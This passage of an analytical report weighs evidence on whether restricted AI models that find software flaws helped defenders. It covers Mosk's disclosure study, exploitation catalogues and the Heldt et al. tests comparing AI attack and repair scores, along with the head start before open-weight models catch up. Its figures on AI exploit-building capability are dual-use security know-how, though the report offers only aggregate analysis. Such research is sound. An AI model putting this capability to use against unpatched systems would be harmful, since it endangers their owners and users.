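The Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison group. Two makers of home routers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about 43% of the group's vulnerabilities. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may publish. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its rules around the time of the launch and found none, but public data cannot show flaws that the authorities kept secret.

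Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, typically 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the Glasswing organisations. Within three months, Mosk could count only eight exploited flaws at the Chinese companies and 59 at the Glasswing organisations. A few more or fewer Chinese cases could change the result noticeably, and Mosk describes the fall in the exploited share as "suggestive rather than established".

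The 26 other large companies are more similar to the Glasswing organisations, and the rise in disclosures is much smaller when measured against them. That comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, because some of the 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the program in June. Anthropic also gave more than 40 unnamed organisations access at the launch. If any of the 26 were among them, the 40% figure is too low.

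Anthropic chose the participants, which had large security teams that might have found more flaws in 2026 anyway. They could also use Anthropic's public models, which the Chinese companies could not. When Mosk separated the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the rise attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%.

The sources of the additional flaws raise a similar doubt. The organisations' own teams each went from finding about 4 flaws a month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped them. But their gains account for only a third of the rise. Finds by outsiders, who had no access to Mythos Preview, rose from 18 to 54. Many of these outsiders were newcomers, and some may have used public AI tools on famous American products rather than Chinese routers. If so, the comparison overstates the restricted model's effect by including some of their work.

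Finally, the Mosk study shows that companies repaired more flaws at about the usual speed, but it has no data on whether their customers installed the fixes.

### What the records of attacks show

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. If AI were helping attackers exploit flaws sooner, entries should appear sooner after disclosure. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE records. The median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the date of the CVE record. Neither measure shows a trend, though the 2026 data cover only flaws published up to mid-July.

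VulnCheck, which keeps a larger list, also found no change in the share of flaws that attackers were using by the day of disclosure. Public exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw, took a median of five days to appear in 2026, compared with one or two in earlier years.

Figures from Google's security company Mandiant seem to contradict this. Attacks began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, but only 5 days after it in 2023. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average. But most of this change happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can also make the average negative while hardly changing the median.

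None of these lists measures how much harm attackers do. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), VulnCheck's Garrity called the company's list of just over 5,000 exploited flaws "imperfect". The list counts a flaw that a government used once the same as one that criminals used to take over hundreds of thousands of machines. If AI let criminals attack ten times as many companies through a flaw already on the list, the count would stay the same.

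### Two explanations for the steady attack figures

Lbath and colleagues offer two interpretations of these records. Defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more serious findings. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways that the catalogues don't record.

The steady repair times and Mosk's results are consistent with defenders having kept pace. But much of the evidence covers only the period before a company releases a fix. Organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the most urgent flaws in 2025, so many of the new fixes have probably not reached every machine. If attackers had wanted more flaws to use, they could have found plenty on unpatched machines.

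Mosk's figures for exploit code suggest that attackers had no shortage of flaws. Relative to the other large companies, the number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number that attackers used did not rise. Mosk says one would expect this if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets. They may be limited by the labour of carrying out attacks, which AI could also reduce.

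Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that governments and criminals already use AI to attack systems, and that it lets unskilled attackers do things they do not understand. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report that AI agents were breaking into hundreds of online shops at a cost of $25 each, but they found no source attributing a measurable share of break-ins to AI.

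Attacks through unknown flaws can also stay hidden for months. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. An attack that began in July 2026 through an AI-found flaw might therefore not appear in any catalogue until May 2027.

The records are good evidence against a large, visible jump in attacks through newly disclosed flaws by mid-2026, but only weak evidence that defenders have gained, because attacks would look much the same if attackers had barely begun to use AI. A fall in zero-days at the companies that scanned their code first would be stronger evidence of a gain, and Mosk's data do not show one yet.

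### Whether AI is better at attack or repair

If attackers adopt AI widely, much will depend on whether it helps them more than it helps the people repairing software. Many tests of this use published flaws, but models may have seen those flaws and their fixes during training. Heldt and colleagues therefore tested seven AI systems in five non-public software environments, which included still-unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately. The systems had up to three hours to attack or repair the software, and a program scored the results from zero to one, with partial credit.

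Attack scores were higher in three of the environments and repair scores in two. On average, attack scores were 0.16 points higher. The systems differed widely. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.04 for attack and also 0.22 for repair. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 for attack and had the highest repair score of the seven systems, 0.32.

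The researchers also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older OpenAI model, succeeded at more repairs (175) than attacks (161). GPT-5.5 managed 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs.

These results do not mean that attackers would win. An "attack" on one of the 209 flaws only had to reproduce the crash, which is far less than breaking into a protected machine. A repair had to stop the crash and leave a program that still built, and in the nonpublic tests it also had to keep the software working. In two sets of cryptography tasks, the systems were better at repair than at attack. The five nonpublic environments were also too few, and too closely tied to the researchers' expertise, to represent software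 in general.

Defenders have information that the systems mostly lacked in the test. Telling the systems where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments, and a company's own developers often already know where to look. Defenders can also test a repair for longer than three hours, which matters because, as described earlier, other exploits sometimes succeeded after a repair had stopped the original one.

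### How long a head start lasts

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders search their code before attackers had a comparable model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Lbath and colleagues compared scores on twelve security benchmarks and estimated a lag of about eight months, with a plausible range of five to ten.

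In this case, the lead was about four months, from when Mythos Preview reached its partners to the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser engine flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on a different test of building attacks.

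The lead may have been even shorter for finding flaws. Schneier points out that the UK institute considered GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable to Mythos Preview, and that Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. But on the test of building attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview 57. Documented use on real software suggests a longer delay. Open-weight models matched the first unaided AI systems after about 10 months, and the first with expert precision after about 14 months. Lbath and colleagues treat those figures as upper limits, because people may use a model for some time before anyone publishes results.

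Once a model is available to download, its developer can't withdraw it or see how people use it. Defenders outside the selected group gain access at the same time as attackers. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

A four-month lead is shorter than the time it usually takes to fix a flaw and install the patch. Companies typically need 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and in 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to install urgent patches. At that pace, a typical customer would be protected 139 to 162 days after the report, three to six weeks after a four-month lead had ended. An eight-month lead would leave nearly three months to spare, but only for flaws that defenders found and reported at the start of the lead.
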